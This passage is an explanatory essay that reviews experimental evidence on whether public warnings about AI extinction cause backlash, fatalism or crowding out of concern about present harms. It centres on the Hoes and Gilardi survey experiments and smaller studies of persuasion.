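# Do extinction warnings about AI backfire? The experimental evidence

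## What backlash would mean, and who expects it

Since 2023, many AI researchers and several heads of companies that build AI have warned the public that the technology could wipe out humanity. The best-known warning is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published on 30 May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

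The sentence contains no mechanism, date, probability or proposal. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, named malicious use and misinformation as immediate risks that governments also had to grapple with. People who heard only the sentence on the evening news would not have learned about these other risks.

Messages that use extinction framing present AI mainly as a possible cause of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control. Writers on AI risk more often use the term "existential risk". Philosophers also apply that term to an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, but Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that people who argue about AI mostly use it to mean extinction, and use it interchangeably with "catastrophic risk" and "extreme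 risk".

Many people reject the warnings because they think the danger is imaginary. A different objection is that warning the public does damage, even if the danger is real.

### Three predicted harms

Critics predict lost trust, fatalism and crowding out. Each would show up differently in a survey experiment, where respondents are randomly assigned to see a particular message or none before answering.

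Lost trust would mean that the public dismisses people who warn about AI as cranks or salesmen and stops listening. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington gives some of the history behind this fear, placing AI at the end of a long line of panics. A magazine announced an age of famine in 1964, and writers in the early 1970s thought the earth could not sustain four billion people, half the number alive now. Some people who believe AI is dangerous also worry about losing the public's trust. If AI causes no catastrophe for fifteen years, they fear, the warnings of 2023 may look silly just as the risk is growing. Lewis also gives a reason, perhaps unintentionally, to doubt that failed warnings do much damage to trust. He remarks that people have quietly forgotten most of the failed prophecies and that new ones still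 have a strong appeal. If people forget failed predictions, those who made them lose little trust.

An experiment would show lost trust if people who had just read an extinction warning trusted its author less than people who had read nothing did. To show damage to the author's reputation, it would also have to find that the loss lasted and made the author's later messages less effective.

Fatalism is the belief that nobody can change the outcome, so action is pointless. A commentator in Freethink's *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk”* complained that the public warnings of 2023 outlined no specific pathway to extinction and so left "a generic sense of alarm, without any possible actions we can take". Such alarm can easily turn into helplessness. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want more public pressure for AI regulation, predict a similar reaction in *From Catastrophic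 to Concrete*. They rely on terror management theory, a psychological theory of how people defend themselves against reminders of death, and infer that most of the public will dismiss a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". They add that people grasp exponential growth poorly and engage little with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

People who expect extinction warnings to cause fatalism offer mostly circumstantial evidence about AI. Three years of prominent warnings produced no mass movement, and few people searched the web for "AI extinction", but nobody knows how many would have marched or searched without the warnings. Avoidance also differs from fatalism, because a person who looks away has not concluded that the case is hopeless. To confirm fatalism, an experiment would have to show that people who read the warning are more likely than those who don't to agree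 that nothing can be done, and that they become less willing to act. A drop in willingness alone would not be enough, since people who disbelieved the warning might show it too.

Crowding out, which researchers also call the distraction hypothesis, is a fall in concern about AI's present harms caused by attention to extinction. An experiment would confirm it if people who read about extinction rated biased algorithms or deepfakes as less serious than people who read nothing did. If extinction rises in a ranking of dangers, another danger must drop, so the ranking will show "crowding out" even if nobody worries less about anything. Separate ratings for each danger avoid this problem.

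Backlash here means a change opposite to the one the message sought, or a loss of trust in its source. A message can fail without causing backlash. Suppose researchers ask people to rate their support for rules on AI from 0 to 10, and people who have read nothing average 6.0 (the figures are invented). If readers of an extinction warning also average 6.0, the warning did not work. If they average 6.2 while readers of a warning about lost jobs average 6.6, the extinction warning worked, but less well. The ratings would show backlash only if its readers averaged below 6.0. The gap between 6.2 and 6.6 matters to campaigners who can buy only one advertisement, but it is not evidence of harm. Much of the evidence people cite against extinction messages is of this kind. For example, existential risk came last when Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people.

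There is some reason to expect true backlash to be rare. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) reports three large survey experiments, one on gun control shortly after a mass shooting. Guess and Coppock looked for people whose opinions moved away from the evidence they were shown. They found no group that did this, and concluded that backlash is "the exception, not the rule". None of the experiments was about AI, and they measured opinions on the issue, so a warning could still reduce trust in the speaker without changing opinions.

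### The critics' case

The editors of *Nature* argued against the warnings in June 2023, under the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, quotes them as dismissing "fearmongering narratives" and likening the talk of extinction to "a magician's sleight of hand". Swoboda and colleagues find two complaints in the editorial. The first is that the image of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to race each other, which brings AI companies investment, weakens calls to regulate them and makes a war with AI weapons more likely. The second is that a narrow group of executives and technologists comes to dominate the discussion and shuts other people out. Both complaints concern companies, governments and who gets a hearing, rather than what ordinary readers think after seeing a warning.

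Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender made a longer and angrier version of the argument in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They start with harms that already have victims, such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. They say company labs publish research that outsiders can't check, including a Microsoft paper claiming to see "sparks" of general intelligence in OpenAI's GPT-4. They argue that people who fear extinction then cite that research, and regulators turn to imaginary scenarios. Their example is the voluntary promises, which they call "toothless", that AI executives made to President Biden in the summer of 2023.

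Hanna and Bender make a persuasive case that the present harms are real. Their evidence that talk of extinction leads to neglect of those harms is the behaviour of executives and the wording of some promises. They don't measure what regulators or the public would have focused on without that talk.

The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* reports that a group of academic ethicists made much the same complaint. Nicolas Kayser-Bril was still making the argument in April 2026. His *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* compares the AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer unfavorable scientific findings by calling for more research. The cigarette makers sowed doubt about a harm, whereas he thinks the AI companies flood the debate with possible future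 harms. Swoboda and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from tobacco. They note that industries under threat have usually played risks down, and that frightening potential regulators would be a risky strategy for a company.

### The replies

Price argues from a rule of risk management and does not try to show that AI will kill anyone. The rule is that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone may ignore it. Hospitals follow this rule when they test many healthy people with chest pain so that they miss very few heart attacks. Criminal courts guard more against false positives, because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake there. Who has to prove what therefore depends on how bad each kind of error is.

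He then asks what level of risk would be tolerable. Commercial aviation has some 36 million flights a year, and if about three of them have serious accidents, the rate is roughly one in ten million. Price treats that as a very crude upper limit for a technology that could end the species. Nobody has shown that the risk from AI is anywhere near that low, so he thinks *Nature* was close to reckless to dismiss it. He recognizes that this rule might seem to let any sufficiently lurid fantasy stop any project, but he points out that leading scientists in the field are raising the alarm and that the probabilities they give are far from tiny.

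This is a good answer to anyone who says the danger deserves no attention, but it doesn't show whether warnings backfire. A risk can deserve serious attention from experts and governments even if a blunt public message about it makes people stop listening.

Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, rejected the crowding-out argument, calling it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. They also gave examples of how the worries connect, such as that algorithms that addict people to their phones may feed a mental health crisis, which would make every other threat harder to handle. Brauner and Chan, in TIME's *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued that work on present problems could help prevent extreme ones. Even Noema's sceptical *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which favours discussing military misuse and the economy, argued that a focus on present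 concerns also works against longer-term existential risks. Learning of a new way in which a technology can go wrong also gives people little reason to worry less about its other faults.

Worry can grow more easily than budgets can, and Price concedes that somebody has to choose how to spend limited time and money. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing bias and abuse from training data, which makes sense as a response to present harms but, on some accounts of the extinction risk, would do nothing to reduce it.

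They also examined the distraction argument premise by premise. As they reconstruct it, the argument claims that talk about existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, leads companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. It concludes that such talk distracts from real harms. They found the claims largely unsupported. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge of investment. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk. Web searches on AI ethics held steady or grew.

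These observations were made while the warnings were circulating, and interest in present harms might have grown faster without them. Risto Uuk, one of the co-authors, also works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. There is better evidence on individual opinion. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) randomly assigned headlines to participants and found no consistent sign that the warnings crowded out concern about present harms. A survey can't show whether the warnings change what legislatures and funders do.

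### How an experiment tells harm from chance

The invented survey about AI rules can show how such a study works. A researcher recruits 1,000 people, and a computer randomly assigns about half of them to read the extinction warning. The rest read nothing and serve as the control group, which shows how people would have answered without the warning. Random assignment matters because people who choose to read about extinction differ from those who don't, perhaps in age or politics. Assigning people at random spreads such differences evenly between the groups, apart from chance variation.

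If the readers average 5.7 and the control group 6.0, the effect size is the difference, a drop of 0.3 points. Another 1,000 people would give a slightly different number, so the researcher also reports a confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. If answers typically lie about two points from the average, the usual 95 per cent interval runs from a drop of 0.55 to a drop of 0.05. Zero lies outside it, which counts as evidence of backlash. With 200 people, the same drop would have an interval from a drop of 0.85 to a gain of 0.25. Because that interval includes zero, a newspaper might report that the smaller study "found no backlash", but its data would also be compatible with a larger backlash than the bigger study found.

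Researchers also report a P value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the message did nothing. In the study of 1,000 it is about 0.018, below the usual threshold of 0.05. But suppose the survey asked ten questions, covering trust, hope, deepfakes and so on. If the answers were unrelated and the warning changed nothing, there would still be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one P value fell below 0.05 by luck. The simplest correction multiplies each P value by the number of tests, which raises 0.018 to 0.18, no longer convincing evidence of an effect.

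The correction works only if everyone knows how many tests there were. Preregistration makes that number public. Before collecting any answers, researchers publish their questions, groups and planned comparisons, so they cannot run thirty comparisons and report only the two that came out well. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across three studies. Even if none of the 69 effects existed, three or four results would be expected to fall below the 0.05 threshold by chance, so their adjusted P values deserve more weight than the raw ones.

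An average can hide people who moved against the message. Guess and Coppock stress that an average shift against the message proves that at least some people backlashed, but the absence of such a shift doesn't prove that nobody did. Researchers usually address this by looking separately at the people most likely to resist, who here would be those already convinced that AI is harmless. Each such group is smaller than the whole sample, so its confidence interval is wider, and each adds another test to correct for.

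The evidence on AI is limited because extinction warnings reached a wide public only in 2023 and few researchers have yet tested them in randomised experiments. In nearly all of those experiments, participants answer questions only once, in the same sitting as the message, so the results cannot show whether a speaker's reputation suffers later.

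## Headline experiments: do extinction warnings crowd out concern about present harms?

The crowding-out hypothesis rests on what psychologists call the "finite pool of worry", the idea that people have a limited supply of emotional energy, so a new fear leaves less for old ones. Someone who has just read that AI may end the human race would then worry less about biased hiring software.

Researchers have mostly tested the idea that one worry crowds out another on climate change, with mixed results. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 review of what weighs on young people's mental health and sleep, cites evidence that worry about the climate and online discussion of it fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that climate worry also falls during armed conflicts. But *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021)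 found little sign of a drop. It surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020, and they still called climate change a bigger threat than the virus. Neither finding comes from an experiment. The UK study had no comparison group unaffected by the pandemic, so concern about the climate might have grown faster without it.

*Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* (2026) describes two theories that predict the reverse. One is that worry generalises, so fear of one thing makes people more afraid of others. The other is that living through one danger makes people more alert to danger in general. The paper also describes a deliberate form of crowding out, in which people facing an acute threat give slower dangers lower priority even though they still have the emotional capacity to worry about them.

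Fear of extinction from AI has an extra reason to spread to fear of deepfakes, because both would come from the same technology, unlike climate change and a virus. An experiment can show whether the fear spreads.

### What the participants read and rated

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three such experiments in the first half of 2024. They recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Study 1, on 1 February, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants in one study could not join a later one. The samples were balanced for ideology and gender, but paid participants may still differ from the general population in other ways, such as how much they already know about AI.

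Each study had four groups. One read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat to humanity, each with the article's opening lines. A second read five about harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines.

Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. A tabloid's story about killer machines and a broadsheet's story about biased loan decisions differ in tone and political slant as well as subject, and a reader might react to any of these. Using one style leaves subject as the main explanation for a difference between groups, but makes the headlines somewhat less realistic. Participants also read news coverage, so the results may not carry over to a scientist's plea or a campaign advertisement.

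In Study 1, participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various outcomes. This combines two questions, so someone who thinks AI could put millions out of work, but expects governments to prevent it, has no good answer. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this "capability" measure mixed up how probable people thought an outcome was with how bad they thought it would be.

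Participants in Study 2 therefore rated separately how likely an outcome was within the next ten years (likelihood) and how significant it would be if it happened (impact), both on scales from 1 to 10. Participants in Study 3 rated capability, likelihood and impact, and they rated capability on both a 1-to-5 and a 1-to-10 scale to allow comparison with Study 1. In the first two studies, each person rated one randomly chosen statement about existential risks, one about immediate risks and one about benefits. In Study 3, each person rated all the statements of each kind, in random order.

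Hoes and Gilardi rewrote the questionnaire after seeing results, which can be a way of hunting for a better answer. Here it looks more like ordinary repair, because they registered their hypotheses separately for each study (18, then 27, then 24) and documented the changes. They also ran a factor analysis, which checks which answers tend to rise and fall together. Answers about existential risks formed one cluster and answers about immediate risks another, so respondents treated them as separate subjects. If every answer had reflected one general attitude to AI, the experiment could never have found that one worry displaced the other.

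The questionnaire makes crowding out harder to detect because everyone rated at least one existential statement. Even the control group, which was supposed to hear nothing about extinction, encountered the idea this way, several times in Study 3.

### What the headlines changed

Respondents in Study 3 started out thinking that AI was both less capable of causing existential harms and less likely to cause them than immediate harms. They rated the impact of the two about equally. In the University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that people "are much more worried about present risks".

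In *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong blogger praised the study but objected to that reading. The blogger argued that people may only think extinction is less likely than harms that have already happened, which is sensible. The objection is sound, and the likelihood question also covered only ten years, so a respondent who feared extinction in thirty years would have given it a low score.

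The equal impact ratings are odder, because taken literally they imply that respondents thought a catastrophe for humanity would matter about as much as biased software or lost jobs. More probably, a scale that stops at 10 cannot separate very bad outcomes from unimaginably bad ones, or people had trouble imagining the catastrophe. Either way, impact is a crude measure, and the only apparent crowding out was on that measure.

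The table gives Hoes and Gilardi's coefficients for the extinction headlines. Each is the change in the average rating, in points on the scale shown, and a plus sign means more concern. The table shows "under 0.005" where the article prints a P value of 0.00.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Raw P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.005 | under 0.005 |
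| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | under 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.005 | under 0.005 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
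| Likelihood, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | under 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The first three rows show that the headlines worked as a treatment, although the effect was small. People who read them thought AI more capable of catastrophe than people who read nothing. On a scale from 1 to 5, the rise was 0.25, or about 6 per cent of the range, which is equivalent to one reader in four moving up a single point and the rest not moving. On a scale from 1 to 10, the rise was 0.31, or only about 3 per cent of the range, and it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

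The other seven rows are about crowding out, and six of them show effects in the opposite direction from what the critics predict. In Study 1, people who read about extinction also rated AI as more capable of immediate harm, by 0.18 points. That increase is about two thirds the size of the one for existential risk, as we would expect if one fear spreads to another, and it is the only one of the seven results with an adjusted P value below 0.05.

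The LessWrong blogger went further and wrote that information about extinction "seems to clearly increase" concern about immediate risks, at least as much as information about those risks does. "Clearly" is too strong, because although Study 1 supports an increase, the increases in Study 3, which had the larger sample, were smaller. None of them remained statistically significant after correction, and three of the four were small enough to be due to chance. If the headlines do make people more worried about present harms, the effect is weak.

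### The one result that looks like crowding out

The exception is the impact rating in Study 2. People who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the 10-point scale than the control group did. The raw P value is tiny, and the adjusted one is 0.051, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. Missing the threshold by 0.001 is not a good reason to dismiss the result, which fits the critics' prediction.

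In Study 2, the same headlines that lowered the rated impact of immediate harms also raised their rated likelihood by 0.36, which softens the finding. If a typical person began at 7 on both scales (an invented figure), multiplying likelihood by impact, as a crude measure of overall concern, would give 49 before the headlines and 7.36 × 6.58, or about 48, after them. The two shifts nearly cancel. However, the rise in likelihood has an adjusted P value of 0.37, so it is much less secure than the fall in impact.

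The other is that people who have just read a story about the end of humanity may use the impact scale differently. A deepfake looks small next to extinction, so someone might rate it 6 instead of 7 and still want deepfakes banned as much as before.

Study 3 repeated the impact question, and the estimate was a rise of 0.11 with a P value of 0.45. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there was no significant effect. The estimate and P value are enough to work out how large a fall the data still can't rule out.

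Calculating the confidence interval requires the standard error, which is roughly how much the estimate would typically vary if the researchers repeated the study with new people. In a large sample, a P value of 0.45 means that the estimate is about 0.755 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is the estimate, 0.11, divided by 0.755, or 0.146. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, which is 0.285 here, so it runs from −0.18 to +0.40.

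Study 3's results are thus hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.18 points, which is well short of the 0.42 in Study 2. A fall of 0.18 would result if 18 in every 100 readers lowered their rating by one point and the rest kept theirs the same. A fall of 0.1 remains quite possible, as does a rise of 0.3. The same calculation gives intervals of −0.18 to +0.32 for the likelihood of immediate harms in Study 3, and −0.11 to +0.39 for capability on the 10-point scale. None of these intervals includes a large loss of concern.

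Study 3's larger sample is not a good reason to favor its result over Study 2's on this question, because it did not really make Study 3 the stronger test. With 4,800 people against 3,000, Study 3 should have had a standard error about a fifth smaller. But Study 2's raw P value is under 0.005, which implies a standard error of at most about 0.15, so Study 3 was roughly as precise as Study 2 and perhaps less so.

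The standard error of 0.146 is also larger than one would expect with 1,200 people per group. It implies that ratings had a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, when the largest possible on this scale is 4.5 (half the people choosing 1 and the other half 10). Perhaps only some of the participants answered each version of the questions. The article doesn't give the number of answers behind each coefficient.

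If the two studies are about equally credible, it makes sense to average them, giving more weight to the more precise one. Study 2's P value was rounded to zero, so its standard error has to be estimated from the adjusted P value. If the correction multiplied the raw value by 27, the number of hypotheses in that study, the raw value was about 0.0019 and the standard error about 0.135. The pooled estimate is then a fall of 0.17 points, with an interval from −0.37 to +0.02. With a raw value of 0.005, the highest that would still round to zero, the pooled fall is 0.15 points and the interval runs from −0.35 to +0.06. With 0.0005, the fall is 0.20 points and the interval, from −0.39 to −0.02, excludes zero.

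So the article's rounded figures are not precise enough to settle whether the headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms. Anyone can recover the missing digits from the data and code that Hoes and Gilardi deposited in the Harvard Dataverse, a public archive. Either way, the pooled fall is somewhere near 0.15 to 0.2 points on a 10-point scale, which a believer in crowding out could fairly call a small effect in the predicted direction.

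Pooling also assumes that both studies estimated the same effect, which may not be true. The gap between −0.42 and +0.11 is about two and a half standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in a hundred tries. That figure slightly overstates how surprising the gap is, because the gap was singled out for being large. A method that lets the true effect differ between studies puts the average at about −0.16, with an interval from roughly −0.7 to +0.4, which is too wide to be useful.

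National differences could explain part of the gap between Studies 2 and 3, but they can hardly explain all of it. Half of Study 2's participants were British, while all of Study 3's were American. If the Americans in Study 2 had raised their ratings by 0.11 points, as those in Study 3 did, the Britons would have had to lower theirs by 0.95 points to produce the average change of −0.42, and that drop would be more than twice as large as any shift in the table.

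Luck is a more likely explanation. The fall of 0.42 was the most dramatic of many results in its study, and such results tend to be partly flukes and to shrink when someone repeats the study.

A third possibility, more favorable to the critics, is that the contrast with extinction caused the fall and the fuller questionnaire in Study 3 hid it. Everyone in that study, including the control group, rated all the existential statements, so many control respondents had already thought about extinction when they judged deepfakes. Both groups would have felt the contrast, and the gap between them would have closed. This is a guess, but it can be tested because Study 3 put its statements in random order. If contrast is at work, control respondents who rated the existential statements first should have given immediate harms lower impact scores.

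### The outcomes outside the article

Ratings of capability, likelihood and impact cover only a small part of what the critics fear. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes across the three studies. The short article reports effects for only a few of them, and the others are in many ways more interesting.

The researchers asked participants how important they found other societal issues. This is the most direct test of the finite pool of worry, because it would detect a fall in concern about issues unrelated to AI. The critics' complaint was about AI's present harms, but some also feared that talk of AI extinction would draw attention away from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The article mentions this measure but reports no result for it.

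Participants also said whether they supported a petition for responsible AI development and whether they would sign it. Signing is the closest of the measures to taking action, so a drop in willingness to sign among people who had read about extinction would have worried campaigners more than a lower score on an impact scale. It would also have been relevant to whether such warnings make people fatalistic. Other measures covered conspiracies and belief in falsehoods unrelated to AI, which could show whether alarming headlines make people more credulous in general.

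In Study 2 Hoes and Gilardi added measures of support for AI governance and policies, how powerful people think AI is, and their feelings toward it. Support for governance might be the most useful measure for this debate. If extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of deepfakes by a fraction of a point but raised support for regulating AI, an advocate for victims of deepfakes could reasonably accept that trade. If support for regulation fell too, the lower impact rating would look much more serious. Study 3 kept only the measures of capability, likelihood and impact, so it retested the impact rating but none of the measures added in Study 2.

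There is no reason to suspect that the researchers buried an awkward result. The short article openly addresses one of many preregistered questions, the distraction hypothesis, and the supplement includes a "populated" pre-analysis plan, which researchers fill in after the fact. Still, the article does not report enough to prove that extinction talk leaves people's priorities and behaviour alone. The title's flat claim that existential risk narratives "do not distract" is also stronger than the results section, which reports no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones.

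### What individual opinions leave out

The study changed few minds in public. In remarks quoted by the LessWrong blogger, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil* and had been on the critics' side, called it a "nice paper" and said he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He added that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier, for other reasons.

Narayanan separates two versions of the crowding-out argument, one about the opinions of individuals, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, and one about the coalitions of advocates who influence policy. He thinks the second has failed too, because since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, people who work on AI safety and people who work on AI ethics have benefited from each other's efforts, though they have generally been unwilling to cooperate. The order did cover bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs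 as well as catastrophic risks. But that was one government's decision, made while it was listening to both camps, and we can't tell from it what would have happened if only one camp had been heard.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that briefly discusses the distraction debate, limits its conclusion in much the same way. It counts the experiments as evidence against "a simple individual-level distraction hypothesis" but leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can leave documented social, economic and environmental harms in a blind spot. The two are compatible, since a civil servant may worry about wrongful arrests as much as ever and still spend the year preparing for a summit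 on catastrophic risk.

Experiments that show headlines to one person at a time also miss any effect that spreads between people. Participants in Zurich's surveys could not see what others were worrying about. The Noema essay that called the extinction threat an illusion argued in 2023 that people take cues from one another about what deserves attention, which leads whole societies to focus on the same thing.

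When an editor gives the front page to extinction, another story loses its place, and readers may learn less about harms such as biased software. Comparing the extinction group with the control group doesn't measure this effect, because neither group read anything about biased software. A better test would compare people who read five extinction headlines with people who read five headlines about immediate harms. The experiments included both groups, but the article doesn't report that comparison as a coefficient. The LessWrong blogger makes it by eye, from the averages, in claiming that extinction headlines raised concern about immediate harms at least as much as headlines about those harms did. If that result holds up, replacing stories about present harms with stories about extinction does little to reduce concern about present harms, at least among readers who already know that these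 harms exist.

Swoboda and colleagues found the institutional argument largely unsupported, but they accept its claim that technology executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could draw attention away from present harms. They doubt, however, that executives owe their prominence to talk of extinction. They also note that companies' recent communications show strong concern about immediate harms, and that such harms can hurt their brands.

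Two commenters on the LessWrong post raised objections of a different sort. One suspected that the result holds for people with a passing acquaintance with the subject but not for committed ones, who often dismiss the other camp. The commenter's example was Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on extinction from AI, who has complained that small modern issues derailed the effort to stop AI from killing everyone. The objection is plausible because few of the people answering surveys on Prolific will have been activists, and activists lobby ministers and apply for grants. If they treat the two causes as rivals, money and attention could move from one to the other even if the average citizen's opinion doesn't change.

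The other commenter pointed out that although extinction headlines don't reduce concern about present harms, headlines about present harms could still reduce concern about extinction. The blogger believes this is happening in Washington, where officials now associate the word "safety" so strongly with AI ethics causes that they stop listening before anyone can explain the extinction risk to them. This is an impression from one side of the dispute, and it is no better supported than the critics' original claim. The experiments also contain the data for a first test of it, because one group read only about immediate harms and then rated the existential ones.

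No independent team appears to have published a replication. The evidence against crowding out among individuals therefore comes from one pair of researchers, who recruited participants through one website over five months of 2024.

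## Experiments on whether extinction arguments convince people or put them off

The Zurich experiments used headlines, which state a danger without arguing for it. People who campaign about AI usually argue, in essays, videos and talks, that it could kill everyone and explain how. If such arguments put people off, some of the audience should think extinction less likely afterwards.

A handful of small studies address this question. Campaigners for AI safety ran three of them, and most had no control group, so they are weaker evidence than Hoes and Gilardi's. But some show how many people's views shifted in each direction.

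### Arguments with and without counterarguments

AI Impacts, a research group best known for its surveys of AI researchers, wrote up ten arguments that AI threatens humanity and tested them on the public. One argument was that AI might give some people the power to bring about a future most others would find catastrophic. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, from September 2024, describes four rounds of testing with about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round.

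Participants first estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be "substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven texts, rated from 1 to 5 how compelling it was, and gave their estimate again.

The researchers were puzzled that 21 of the 40 people in the first round lowered their estimate, while 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. Those who lowered it often said they had found the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts came to suspect that the counterarguments listed under each argument were responsible. Estimates rose overall in the second and fourth rounds, which left the counterarguments out. In the main round, 20 per cent of people raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent didn't change it. The average rise for the ten genuine arguments was about 1.3 percentage points.

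With counterarguments, 21 people went down and 7 went up. If the texts had no effect and people were equally likely to go up or down, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 80 tries. The main round's percentages imply that about 100 people went up and 75 went down, and a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 14 tries. The fall with counterarguments is therefore better supported than the rise without them, even though it involved a twelfth as many people. However, AI Impacts changed the texts between rounds instead of assigning the counterarguments at random, so something else about those first 40 people might explain the difference.

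The fall is not good evidence of backlash. People who lower their estimate after reading an argument and a counterargument may have found the counterargument more convincing. The fall still matters for campaigners, because critics usually answer a public warning within a day. A commenter on the AI Impacts post called it "embarrassing (as a human)" that counterarguments reversed the result so easily, and suggested following each counterargument with a response.

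One of the eleven texts was a control. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It came third from bottom at raising readers' estimates, ahead of two real arguments. It also came third from top for being compelling, though readers may have found it a compelling argument that AI will make music. Most of the differences in rank are probably luck, since all eleven texts scored between 2 and 3 on average, and each had only about 45 readers in the main round, of whom perhaps 16 changed their estimate.

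The argument from expert opinion did worst of all, but this may not count against the Center for AI Safety's statement, which relied on its signatories' standing. Participants read that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on extinction, and the average participant had begun at 24 per cent, so anyone who trusted the experts had a reason to lower their estimate. In another comment under the AI Impacts post, a reader guessed that people first give a higher figure than they really believe and then move towards the example. On either explanation, people moved towards the experts' figure, which they would not do if they had stopped trusting the experts.

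### How the answer format changes the answer

AI Impacts collected estimates with a text box, a slider or a row of buttons showing ranges. People using the slider changed their answers much more often, in both directions. Some of those changes were probably accidents, because it is hard to return a slider to exactly the same place. AI Impacts was surprised that people using buttons changed their answers about as often as people typing a number, because a range such as 5–25% should hide small changes.

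The buttons also produced substantially lower estimates before anyone had read an argument. AI Impacts attributes this to two of the buttons, "<1%" and "1–5%", which made a low answer look normal. AI Impacts converted each button to a number using something like the geometric mean of its range, which for 5–25% is 11 per cent. The median first estimate in the study was also 11 per cent, so the "typical" view of the danger may partly reflect how many people clicked that one button.

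Wording also affects how likely people say extinction is. In April 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults and estimated that 9 per cent thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22 per cent within fifty. In a YouGov poll that spring, whose question set no time limit, 17 per cent answered "very likely" and 27 per cent "somewhat likely".

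Most people have probably never estimated the likelihood of human extinction, so they make up a number on the spot, influenced by the answer options they see. A shift of 1.3 points is small compared with the differences that the options alone can make.

### News stories and short texts

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, a 2021 research note, describes an experiment in a nationally representative online survey. People who read a text that framed AI as social progress supported it more than people who read one that framed it as a Pandora's box. Pictures made no difference, even those of menacing AIs from films. The gap is consistent with warnings reducing support for AI, but the favourable text may have caused all of it by raising support.

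The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to make the public aware of such risks, tested real news items. In its first round, in December 2022, 500 American and Dutch participants each read an article or watched a video. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent.

In April 2023 the Observatory ran a second round with 350 Americans, in seven groups of 50. Before and after seeing one item, participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next century, estimated the chance that AI would cause it, and rated their concern from 0 to 10. The table's second column gives the share who listed AI only afterwards or moved it up their list.

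| Item | AI higher on the list | Average estimate (points) | Average concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on how to stop AI going rogue | 52% | about +8 | +1.5 |
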